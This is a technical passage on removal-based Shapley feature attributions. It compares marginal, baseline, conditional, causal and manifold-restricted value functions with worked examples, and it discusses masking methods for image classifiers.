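Integrated gradients, a rival method, moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, changing all features together, and adds up each feature's effect along the way. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), it attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, in proportion to the inputs, while baseline removal attributes 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional split a bit more principled, and they concede that baseline removal, their own method, is likely to create less realistic inputs.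 If the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients runs the model on darker versions of a photograph, while baseline removal mixes black pixels with original ones.

### The causal argument for ignoring correlations

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is correct even when features are strongly correlated. They distinguish the features of a real object, $\tilde{X}_1, \ldots, \tilde{X}_d$, from the inputs that the program receives, $X_1, \ldots, X_d$. For example, an applicant's actual income is a feature, and the number in the income field is an input. Normally each input is a copy of the corresponding feature, so the inputs are correlated whenever the features are. But the inputs don't affect each other; they affect only the output $Y = f(X_1, \ldots, X_d)$.

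Now suppose someone overwrites the inputs in $S$ with the values $x_S$. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal interventions, this is $do(X_S = x_S)$. Overwriting cuts the link between those inputs and the real features behind them. Typing a new number into the income field doesn't change the applicant's job or address, so the other fields stay as they were. Across the population, the other inputs therefore keep the joint distribution they had before, and the average output is

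$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}_{p(X_{\bar{S}})}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditional removal instead uses $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$, which averages over people who really have the values $x_S$. These people also differ from everyone else in their other features, and those differences affect the output. Janzing and colleagues want to measure only the effect of the inputs in $S$. Their derivation requires no knowledge of how the real features influence each other.

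A second model from Merrick and Taly returns 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, whatever their lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, marginal removal gives 0.1 to sex and 0 to lifting. Conditional removal gives 0.05 to each, because everyone in the data who lifts well is a man. The marginal attributions correctly show that the model ignores lifting.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same contrast in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, and the other seven got zero attribution under baseline removal but some credit under conditional removal. Part of that credit is an artefact of estimation, because they conditioned on rows with the same values as the patient. When each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, only the patient's own row matches, and every feature gets the same attribution.

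Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional removal numerically, using linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true attribution of a feature with coefficient $\alpha_j$, and marginal removal came closer to it than conditional removal did. But in a linear model this expression is the marginal Shapley value, so they had already assumed that marginal removal is correct, and the tests add little to the argument.

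The causal claim applies only to the program, not to the world outside it. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales input raises the prediction, though ice cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that changing an input identifies the direct causes of the real outcome under strict conditions: the data must include every relevant variable, no feature may be a consequence of the outcome, and the model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data exactly. Tom Heskes and co-authors want attributions to describe real-world causes, so they don't separate features from inputs. In their version, setting one feature also shifts the features it influences, which requires the analyst to know the causal structure.

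### Outputs that the data never determined

The derivation by Janzing and colleagues holds for every function, including one that returns nonsense on inputs that never occur. The moving company's data contain no women who lift well, but marginal removal creates them. The original model returns 0 for such a woman, while a third model that scores lifting alone returns 1. These two models agree on every applicant in the data, but the attributions are (0.05, 0.45) for the original and (0, 0.5) for the third. The original model's entire attribution to sex comes from its output for a kind of applicant that the data don't contain.

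The output of 0 is informative if a manager wrote the rule "hire men who lift well", because that rule would reject any strong woman who applied. If the model instead learned its function from the data, no training example determined that output, and another training run could have produced a different one.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put a limit on how far two such models can diverge. Let $f$ and $g$ be models whose outputs never exceed $B$ in size, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between them on realistic inputs. If a share $q$ of the filled-in inputs for coalition $S$ is realistic, then

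$$|v_f(S) - v_g(S)| \le q\,\delta + 2B(1 - q).$$

With exact conditional removal, $q = 1$ and only the first term remains. Under marginal and baseline removal, $q$ can be close to zero, so the bound allows almost any difference. For the two hiring models and the coalition that contains only lifting, $\delta = 0$, $q = 0.9$ and $B = 1$. The bound is 0.2 and the actual difference is 0.1. Anyone who controls the model can manipulate marginal and baseline attributions, because these depend on outputs for artificial inputs.

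### Extrapolation in trained models

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied what trained models do on such inputs. (A later version, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.) They criticize permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error grows. Shuffling a column is marginal removal of one feature with all the others kept. They point out that if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

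Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated. Features $x_1$ through $x_5$ all had a weight of 1, so they should rank equally. In each of 50 simulations, they trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, then averaged the rankings across simulations.

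With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other three, and often above $x_9$, which had a weight of 1.2. The linear models still gave the right order. The error therefore occurs only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. In a variant with other weights, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, some error remained even with 5,000 rows.

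A simpler simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The data lie along a diagonal, so the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low is empty. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many points into that corner. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training points in the same leaf, and a leaf that extends into the corner contains only training points from one end of the diagonal or the other. If they come from the low end, the prediction drops although $x_1$ hasn't changed, and the forest appears to rely on $x_2$. Neural networks fail differently. The predictions of one hundred networks trained on data of this kind differed much more from each other away from the diagonal than along it.

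Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that extrapolation is only one reason permutation gives correlated features high importance. When both features affect the outcome, their joint signal is stronger, so a forest splits on them more often. They recommend drawing a feature's replacement values conditionally on the other features, or retraining the model without the feature's information. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under permutation but low when they retrained the model on the shuffled data. Extrapolation accounts for only part of that gap, because retraining also lets correlated columns take over from temperature. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the criticism and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation, including a conditional version of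 permutation importance.

Computing Shapley values mixes features from different inputs more heavily than permutation importance does. Shuffling one column breaks only that column's correlations with the other features, but when a coalition contains half the features, replacing the rest breaks every correlation between the two halves.

### Outliers made by splicing

Frye and colleagues illustrate the problem with spliced handwritten digits, and they also tested Shapley values on a task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. Every point has a hidden value $z$, either 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of $z$. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A point is therefore an outlier because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen.

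An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector made of random trees, was trained for each of eight noise levels, from $\sigma = 0.01$ to $\sigma = 0.15$, and classified every point correctly. An explanation of its output for an outlier counted as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest attributions. Under marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal produced far fewer wrong explanations.

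The cause can be seen in a single coalition, such as one where only features 6 to 10 of an outlier with $z = 0$ are present. All five values are close to 0, as in any ordinary point with $z = 0$. But half of the background rows have $z = 1$, and splicing in the missing features from one of these rows creates an outlier with five values near 0 and fifteen near 1. Features 6 to 20 can therefore get credit for contradictions that the procedure introduced. In one example, the seventh feature got more credit than three of the first five.

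The test favours conditional removal in one respect, because Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that generated the data and could sample from it exactly, which is seldom possible with real data. Their criterion is also strict, since one feature out of place makes the whole explanation wrong. They blame the errors on uncontrolled model behaviour, which doesn't seem quite right, because the splices do break the pattern that ordinary points follow and a high outlier score is the correct output for them. Even a forest that extrapolated perfectly would lead to the same errors.

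### Negative credit for a useful feature

Frye and colleagues also examined global Shapley values, which average over the dataset each feature's contribution to the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The values sum to the model's accuracy, measured by this probability, minus the accuracy it would have if inputs and labels were paired at random. On this reading, a negative value means that the feature makes the model less accurate.

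In one experiment, a neural network used eight physical characteristics to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older or younger than the median age. The characteristics included four weights and three lengths that are tightly correlated, and the network reached 78% accuracy on test data. Marginal removal gave one feature a large negative global value, while the global values stayed positive under conditional removal.

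Frye and colleagues explain the negative sign with a synthetic example whose variables can be thought of as disease severity, treatment intensity and death. Severely ill patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment and death are positively correlated. Among equally ill patients, treatment slightly lowers the risk. Marginal removal gives treatment a negative global value, which they attribute to splices that pair mild illness with intensive treatment more often than occurs in the data.

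However, a negative value can arise without erratic outputs on splices. Suppose the predicted risk of death is $a + b\,x_0 - c\,x_1$, where $x_0$ is severity, $x_1$ is treatment and $c > 0$. If the attribution explains the probability of the correct label, treatment's marginal attribution is $-c(x_1 - \bar{x}_1)$ for a patient who died and $c(x_1 - \bar{x}_1)$ for a survivor, whose correct label has probability one minus the risk. The average over all patients is $-2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, y)$, where $y$ is 1 for death and 0 for survival. This is negative whenever treated patients die more often. It is consistent with the function lowering the risk for treated patients, but it is a wrong measure of how much the treatment column helps the model predict. The abalone result could have the same cause or could come from erratic outputs on splices, and the global values alone are not enough to tell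 which.

### Intervening only where there are data

Blöbaum and Minorics, who wrote the causal defence with Janzing, later accepted part of the criticism. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still regard intervention as the right way to fix a feature, but they want to keep the model within the region $Z$ where the data lie. Their value function is

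$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\bigr].$$

In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to recognise realistic inputs, creates splices as before and gives weight only to those that pass.

In the moving company's data, this rule discards the woman who lifts well. The model that hires men who lift well and the model that scores lifting alone now both get 0 for sex and 0.5 for lifting, as they should if only realistic inputs count. But for the model that hires every man, only male splices remain when lifting is present, so $v(\{\text{lifting}\})$ rises from 0.9 to 1. Lifting then gets 0.05, the same as under conditional removal, although the model doesn't use it.

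## Replacing absent features with values that fit the rest of the input

Conditional removal replaces absent features only with values that occur together with the present ones, so the model never runs on impossible combinations. But it also gives a feature credit for its information about other features, even if the model never uses that feature. The main dispute about conditional removal is whether this credit is an error.

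### Why models that agree on the data get the same explanation

Features in real data can depend on each other so strongly that they satisfy equations. Frye and colleagues consider $d$ features determined by only $k$ hidden quantities, with almost no noise. Every real input then satisfies $d-k$ equations, and anyone can use these to rewrite the model without changing its predictions on real data.

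Suppose that $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and both are 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. For any number $c$, the model $f_c = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$ returns $x_1$ on every real input, because the bracket is zero. The attributions at (1, 1) are:

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ ($c = 0$) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $x_2$ ($c = -1$) | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ ($c = 10$) | (5.5, −5) | (1/4, 1/4) |

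As with sex and its proxy, marginal removal distinguishes the three models because it uses their outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), inputs that never occur. Conditional removal gives them the same attributions because it uses only their outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all three agree.

Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal by arguing that it is the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability. If $f(x)$ is the probability of a disease given all the features, then the probability given only some of them must be the average of $f$ over the absent features' possible values, weighted by how likely those values are given the present features. This argument is convincing if $v(S)$ is supposed to be a prediction from partial information, but it doesn't apply if $v(S)$ is supposed to measure the effect of overwriting some inputs.

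### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The first row of the table is the example that Janzing and colleagues use against conditional removal. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The coalition values at (1, 1) differ between the two rules in only one place:

| Removal rule | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
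| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |

Under conditional removal, $x_2$ raises the value by 1/2 when added first, because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$. It adds nothing when added second, so its attribution is the average, 1/4. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a feature's non-zero conditional attribution doesn't show that the model depends on that feature.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Let $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. If they are jointly Gaussian, the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\rho x_1$, and vice versa. The coalition values are then

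$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad v(\{1\}) = b_1x_1 + b_2\rho x_1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = b_2x_2 + b_1\rho x_2, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2.$$

Feature 1 adds $b_1x_1 + \rho b_2x_1$ if it arrives first. If it arrives second, it adds $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) = b_1x_1 - \rho b_1x_2$. The average of the two is

$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2\bigr),$$

and exchanging the indices gives $\phi_2$. The term $b_1x_1$ is the marginal attribution. The rest is a transfer between the features: feature 1 gains $\rho b_2x_1/2$ for helping to predict feature 2, and loses $\rho b_1x_2/2$ because feature 2 helps to predict it. The derivation only needs the conditional means to be straight lines, so it also works for two binary features.

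With $b = (1, 0)$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the attributions are 0.55 and 0.45, so a feature with a coefficient of zero gets almost half the credit. At $x = (1, -1)$ they are 1.45 and −0.45, because the low $x_2$ lowers the expected value of $x_1$, and the actual $x_1$ is well above it. The transfer vanishes when $b_2x_1 = b_1x_2$, for example when $b_1 = b_2$ and $x_1 = x_2$.

The attributions also change with the population. Applying the same model to a population where the correlation is only 0.1 changes the attributions at (1, 1) to 0.95 and 0.05. Taufiq and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the feature distribution a main defect of conditional removal.

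### The reply that conditional values measure information

Defenders of conditional removal answer that $x_2$ deserves credit because anyone who knows $x_2$ can predict the output. Frye and colleagues make this precise for a model that has learned the data perfectly, so that its output for class $y$ is the true probability $p(y \mid x)$. Averaging over the absent features then gives

$$v(S) = \int p(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar{S}})\; dx_{\bar{S}} = p(y \mid x_S),$$

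which is the best possible prediction of the outcome from the features in $S$ alone. The attribution of a feature is therefore its average contribution to predicting the outcome.

Frye and colleagues tested conditional Shapley values on survey data about drug use. A random forest used ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a person had ever taken ecstasy, to predict whether that person had taken LSD. It was right for 82.2% of the test cases, and the larger class made up 57% of the data. They computed conditional values for this forest by replacing a person's absent answers with those of a random person who had given the same answers to the present questions. They then trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten features, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ forests in all, and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. The two sets of values agreed, but the marginal values of the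 original forest were different.

The comparison covers averages over the whole dataset, not explanations for individual people, and Frye and colleagues show the agreement in a bar chart but don't measure it. The agreement is still good evidence that conditional values describe how well features predict the outcome, at least when the model is accurate. But it also supports part of the objection, because the 1,024 forests were trained without reference to the original one, so values they can reproduce are mostly facts about the data. The model matters more when it is poor. If it returned the same number for everyone, all conditional attributions would be zero, however informative the features were.

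A feature that carries information may share that information with other features. With a baseline of zero, the product and OR models both gave each feature an attribution of 1/2 at (1, 1), although the features are useful only in combination in the product and interchangeable in the OR. *InstaSHAP* proves that Shapley values can't distinguish these two kinds of interaction, and proposes a check. The analyst trains an additive model, which sums one curve per feature, and trusts the SHAP values if the additive model is as accurate as the original. This check can reveal features that work only in combination, but it misses redundant ones. For example, the model $f = x_1$ is additive, so it passes even when conditional removal gives half the credit to $x_2$.

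### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the better rule depends on the application. They recommend marginal removal, which is true to the model, for an applicant who wants to know which changes would improve their chance of getting a loan. For a biologist who wants to know which genes are related to a blood cancer, they recommend conditional removal, which is true to the data and identified more of the relevant genes in their test.

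Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, make a similar point with a single function. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Each feature is 1 half of the time, and the two are equal in 70% of cases. At (1, 1) the conditional attributions are 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$. In a court, $x_1$ could be a record of earlier offences and $x_2$ the defendant's race. The defendant is entitled to learn that the model doesn't use race, so race should get an attribution of zero. In a hospital, $x_1$ could be a high heart rate and $x_2$ obesity. A patient at risk of a heart attack may want to know that losing weight could lower their heart rate and so the predicted risk, which is a reason to give obesity some credit.

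The distinction resolves the dispute over the unused feature, because the two sides were measuring different things, but it is less useful for choosing a removal rule. The hospital case supports a causal explanation, not a conditional one. Conditional removal would give obesity the same credit if a high heart rate caused obesity, or if a third condition caused both, and in those cases losing weight wouldn't lower the heart rate. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but use conditional removal because analysts seldom know them. *InstaSHAP* likewise objects that the causal defence of marginal removal covers only the causes of the model's prediction.

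The loan case has a related weakness. Marginal removal is the right guide if the applicant can change one column without changing the others, but a higher income may come with a new job and a new address. The labels also oversimplify. Michiels and colleagues object that conditional values are true to both the model and the data, since they still average the outputs of a particular model. Marginal values can depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur.

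Experiments of this kind can't settle which rule to use either. Michiels and colleagues imagined a mayor who wants to raise house prices and sets the features with the most negative attributions to their average values. With a linear model of prices in Boston, averaged over 200 towns, marginal attributions produced the fastest rise. But in a linear model, the marginal attribution is the change in output from setting a feature to its average, with the sign reversed, so no other result was possible, as Michiels and colleagues acknowledge. When they instead set each feature to the value expected given the unchanged ones, a third kind of attribution produced the fastest rise, which also follows from the algebra.

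This third kind comes from splitting each conditional contribution in two. When feature $i$ joins a coalition, the direct part is the change in output from setting $x_i$ while the remaining absent features keep their old distribution. The dependent part is the further change when that distribution adjusts to the new information. For the two-feature linear model the split is

$$\phi_1 = \underbrace{b_1x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}b_1x_2}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{\rho}{2}b_2x_1}_{\text{dependent}}.$$

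With $b = (1, 0)$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the attribution of 0.45 to the unused feature at (1, 1) falls entirely in the dependent part, so a defendant and a patient could both find what they need in the same chart. The direct part is always zero for a feature the model ignores, but it can differ from the marginal attribution. Feature 1 has a direct part of 0.55 and a marginal attribution of 1, because in half of the feature orderings the direct part compares $x_1$ with its expected value given $x_2$.

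### Estimating the conditional distribution

Frye and colleagues could look up matching people in the drug survey because ten yes-or-no questions allow only 1,024 combinations of answers. Most datasets have too few matching rows, so the analyst needs a model of the data that can fill in any set of absent features from the present ones.

The simplest choice is a multivariate Gaussian distribution, one of the approaches that Aas and co-authors introduced for Shapley values in 2019. The analyst estimates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features once. For each coalition, the matrix $A = \Sigma_{\bar{S}S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ holds the coefficients for predicting the absent features from the present ones, where the subscripts select the rows and columns of absent and present features. The absent features then follow a Gaussian with

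$$\text{mean } \mu_{\bar{S}} + A\,(x_S - \mu_S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{\bar{S}\bar{S}} - A\,\Sigma_{S\bar{S}}.$$ For two standardised features, this reduces to a mean of $\rho x_1$ and a variance of $1 - \rho^2$. The analyst draws samples from this distribution, combines them with $x_S$, runs the model on each and averages the outputs.

Columns in real data are often skewed or bounded, so a Gaussian can fill in impossible values such as negative rainfall. Aas and co-authors also proposed a Gaussian copula, which avoids this problem. It replaces each value with the point of the same rank on a standard bell curve, fits the Gaussian to these transformed values, draws samples as before and converts them back to the original scale. Michiels and colleagues used it to explain a model of forest fires in Algeria. Each column keeps its own distribution, but the dependence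 between columns must still be Gaussian. For example, if $x_2 = x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, the two are uncorrelated, so both methods would treat them as independent.

A neural network can learn more complicated patterns. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which compresses an input into a few hidden numbers $z$ and reconstructs the input from them. An encoder $q(z \mid x)$ does the compression and a decoder $p(x \mid z)$ the reconstruction. They added a masked encoder $r(z \mid x_S)$, which has to guess $z$ from the present features alone and sees the value −1 in place of every absent one. Training maximises

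$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid x_S)\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second penalises the masked encoder when its distribution differs from the full encoder's, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measuring the difference. The third keeps the hidden numbers close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, with a strength $\beta$ that the analyst sets. To fill in absent features, the analyst draws $z$ from the masked encoder and passes it to the decoder. Repeated draws give several plausible completions of the same partial input.

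Frye and colleagues also found a way to measure the quality of such estimates without knowing the true conditional distribution. They take real inputs, sample coalitions with the Shapley weights, and average the squared difference between $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$. The true conditional expectation minimises this error but can't eliminate it, because the present features don't fully determine the output. On the drug data the error was 0.0634 for marginal removal, 0.0536 for the autoencoder and 0.0436 for exact matching. Even with only ten binary features, the autoencoder achieved about half of the improvement that exact matching made over marginal removal.

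Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and no exact solution is available. The error fell from 0.0448 with marginal removal to 0.0257 with the autoencoder. A surrogate model trained on partial inputs reached 0.0121, so the autoencoder removed at most 58% of the avoidable error.

Conditional distributions are hard to learn when there are many features. Each coalition requires its own distribution, and one network has to represent all $2^d$ of them after seeing a tiny share during training. A Gaussian has fewer parameters, but with 1,000 features it still needs almost 500,000 correlations, and the matrix $\Sigma_{SS}$ has no inverse if there are more present features than rows of data. The more features the network fills in, the more likely it is to produce a combination that doesn't occur. The model being explained then runs on off-distribution inputs again, and equivalent models are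 no longer guaranteed the same explanation.

TreeSHAP's shortcut for decision trees, which follows both branches at a split on an absent feature, is a possible alternative to estimation. Frye and colleagues found that on the drug data its values roughly matched the marginal values rather than the exact conditional ones. It also gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, which trees tend to split on first.

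### Value functions that change the intervention or the inputs

Several proposals replace $v$ with something between marginal and conditional removal. A convenient test is the unused-feature example, in which $f = x_1$, $x_1 = x_2$ and the input is (1, 1).

Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and co-authors, use

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

where the intervention applies to the real features, so it changes a feature's effects but leaves its causes alone. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also makes $x_1$ equal to 1, and the attributions are (1/4, 1/4), as under conditional removal. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a third variable causes both, setting $x_2$ doesn't affect $x_1$, and the attributions are (1/2, 0), as under marginal removal. This is the distinction that the hospital case requires: obesity gets credit only if it raises the heart rate. A wrong arrow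 in the analyst's causal graph can move half of an attribution from one feature to another.

In their method, ManifoldShap, Taufiq and colleagues keep the intervention but discard unrealistic inputs. In the example, setting $x_2 = 1$ leaves only the input (1, 1), because (0, 1) never occurs. So $v(\{2\}) = 1$, and the attributions are again (1/4, 1/4). The method protects against manipulation of the model outside the data, but when features are perfectly correlated, it doesn't solve the problem Janzing and colleagues raised.

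When the correlation is imperfect, the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the realistic region. For the Gaussian features with $\rho = 0.9$, suppose an input counts as realistic if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by at most 1, which covers about 97% of the data. The unused feature then gets an attribution of 0.36 at (1, 1). If the limit is 3, the region includes practically all the data but also a lot of empty space, and the attribution falls to 0.03. A classifier that is slightly too lenient could therefore make ManifoldShap behave almost like marginal removal. With many features, few random splices may land in the region, and the estimate then rests on those few.

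Yeh and co-authors instead reduce the weight of unrealistic inputs. Their joint-baseline values, from *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiply the output by the probability density of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar{S}}).$$

Absent features take baseline values $b$, as in ordinary baseline removal, but the value function gives the model's output little weight when almost no data lie near the resulting input. Yeh and co-authors state conditions intended to keep a value function faithful to both the model and the data, and prove that only this one meets them. They also prove that altering the model where data are scarce cannot change the attributions much.

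Taufiq and colleagues object that these values explain the product $f \cdot p$ rather than $f$. Their counterexample has two independent standard Gaussian features and the model $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density $p$ is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so the product is proportional to $\exp(-x_2^2/2)$, which doesn't contain $x_1$. As a result, $x_1$ gets zero although it is the only feature the model uses, and any credit goes to $x_2$. The objection seems decisive if the goal is to explain a prediction, because the attributions add up to a difference in $f \cdot p$, which has no obvious meaning to the person affected.

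| Value function | $v(\{2\})$ | Attributions at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Causal, $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Causal, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) |
| ManifoldShap | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Joint baseline, $b = (0, 0)$ | 0 | (1/4, 1/4) |

The joint baseline gives equal credit for a different reason from the other rules. Neither feature has value alone, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probability zero. The pair is worth $1 \cdot 1/2$.

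### Explaining the outcome and not the model

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that conditional values can mislead even a reader who only wants to learn about the data. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to test for diabetes ($Y = 1$), but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on carbohydrate intake $C$, diabetes and noise $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

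In this example, breakfast intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Intake does not affect diabetes, but it helps to interpret the glucose reading. At a glucose level of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% for a patient with an intake of 20 and about 21% for one with an intake of 60, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose.

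For the patient with the small breakfast, conditional removal gives 0.44 to glucose and 0.41 to breakfast. Across patients, a high intake gets negative credit, so a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. This is collider bias, in which two independent causes become correlated once we know their common effect. Marginal removal wouldn't help, because a good predictor uses the breakfast column. Martin and Haufe report that causal Shapley values also give breakfast spurious negative credit, because they too explain the predictor.

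Their remedy treats the feature under study differently from the other features, which form its context. It observes the feature but intervenes on the context, and it uses the real outcome $Y$ in place of the model's output. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_i = x_i,\, do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

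and the usual Shapley weights average these contributions. If someone sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer carries any information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. Glucose keeps its 0.44. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero whenever the causal graph implies that it is independent of the outcome. Intervening on the scored feature as well, as an earlier method called do-Shapley does, would give glucose zero too, because changing a glucose level doesn't change whether the patient has diabetes.

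The new values don't preserve efficiency, since the prediction for this patient exceeds the average by 0.84 but the attributions add up to only 0.44. The evidence is also mostly from simulations. In one, conditional values gave a high body-mass index negative credit for diabetes, while cc-Shapley gave it positive credit. In a real dataset of eight proteins with a known causal graph, the method restored a slightly positive relation between two proteins that conditional values had blurred or reversed. The standard of comparison was the simple association between the proteins, which may not be the right answer when several causes act together.

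The computation requires the causal graph and two fitted models for each feature and context, or 2,048 fits for eight features. Martin and Haufe don't apply the method to images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning across pictures. The method also can't replace the other rules in an audit, because $f$ doesn't appear in the formula. A hospital's network that misused the breakfast column would get the same values as one that used it correctly.

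## Removing parts of an image

An image classifier reads a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels as a grid of 50,176 positions with three colour values at each, and no value marks a pixel as missing. Zero is black, the highest value is white, and real objects can have any colour in between. A convolutional network can't skip a position, because it slides small filters across the picture and needs a number everywhere. Many analysts replace the removed pixels with black, since a linear model ignores an input of zero. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that black is an arbitrary choice once a network adds constants to its sums or only part of the picture is black.

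Single pixels also make poor features. A pixel's neighbours usually have nearly the same colour, so removing one pixel removes almost no information. As with copied columns in a table, Shapley values then split the credit for one object among thousands of pixels, and each share is too small to interpret. Analysts therefore group pixels into larger features. Dividing the photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 features. Algorithms such as SLIC and Quickshift instead group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into irregular segments called superpixels.

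Grouping reduces the redundancy but doesn't eliminate it, because a dog is still recognisable when half of it is removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cite findings that some classifiers keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when 80% of each picture is blacked out at random.

### What each fill erases, leaves and adds

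| Fill | Erases | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | all content in the region | the region's outline | sharp edges and a black shape |
| Grey or mean colour | all content in the region | the region's outline | edges and a grey shape |
| Random noise | all content in the region | the region's outline | grain that photographs don't have |
| Blur | texture and fine detail | large shapes and colours | an out-of-focus area |
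| Inpainting | the original pixels | whatever the surroundings imply | invented content |

Filling a region with grey is often the same as filling it with the mean colour, because the average colour of ImageNet is a grey. Noise removes the region only if it replaces the pixels. If the analyst adds noise to the existing pixels, much of the image remains, and a region that a noise-tolerant classifier relies on will seem unimportant.

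Replacing removed patches with a fixed colour always gives zero attribution to patches that already have that colour, because removing them leaves the input unchanged. With a black baseline, for example, the black parts of a cat get zero attribution even if the model uses them to recognise the cat.

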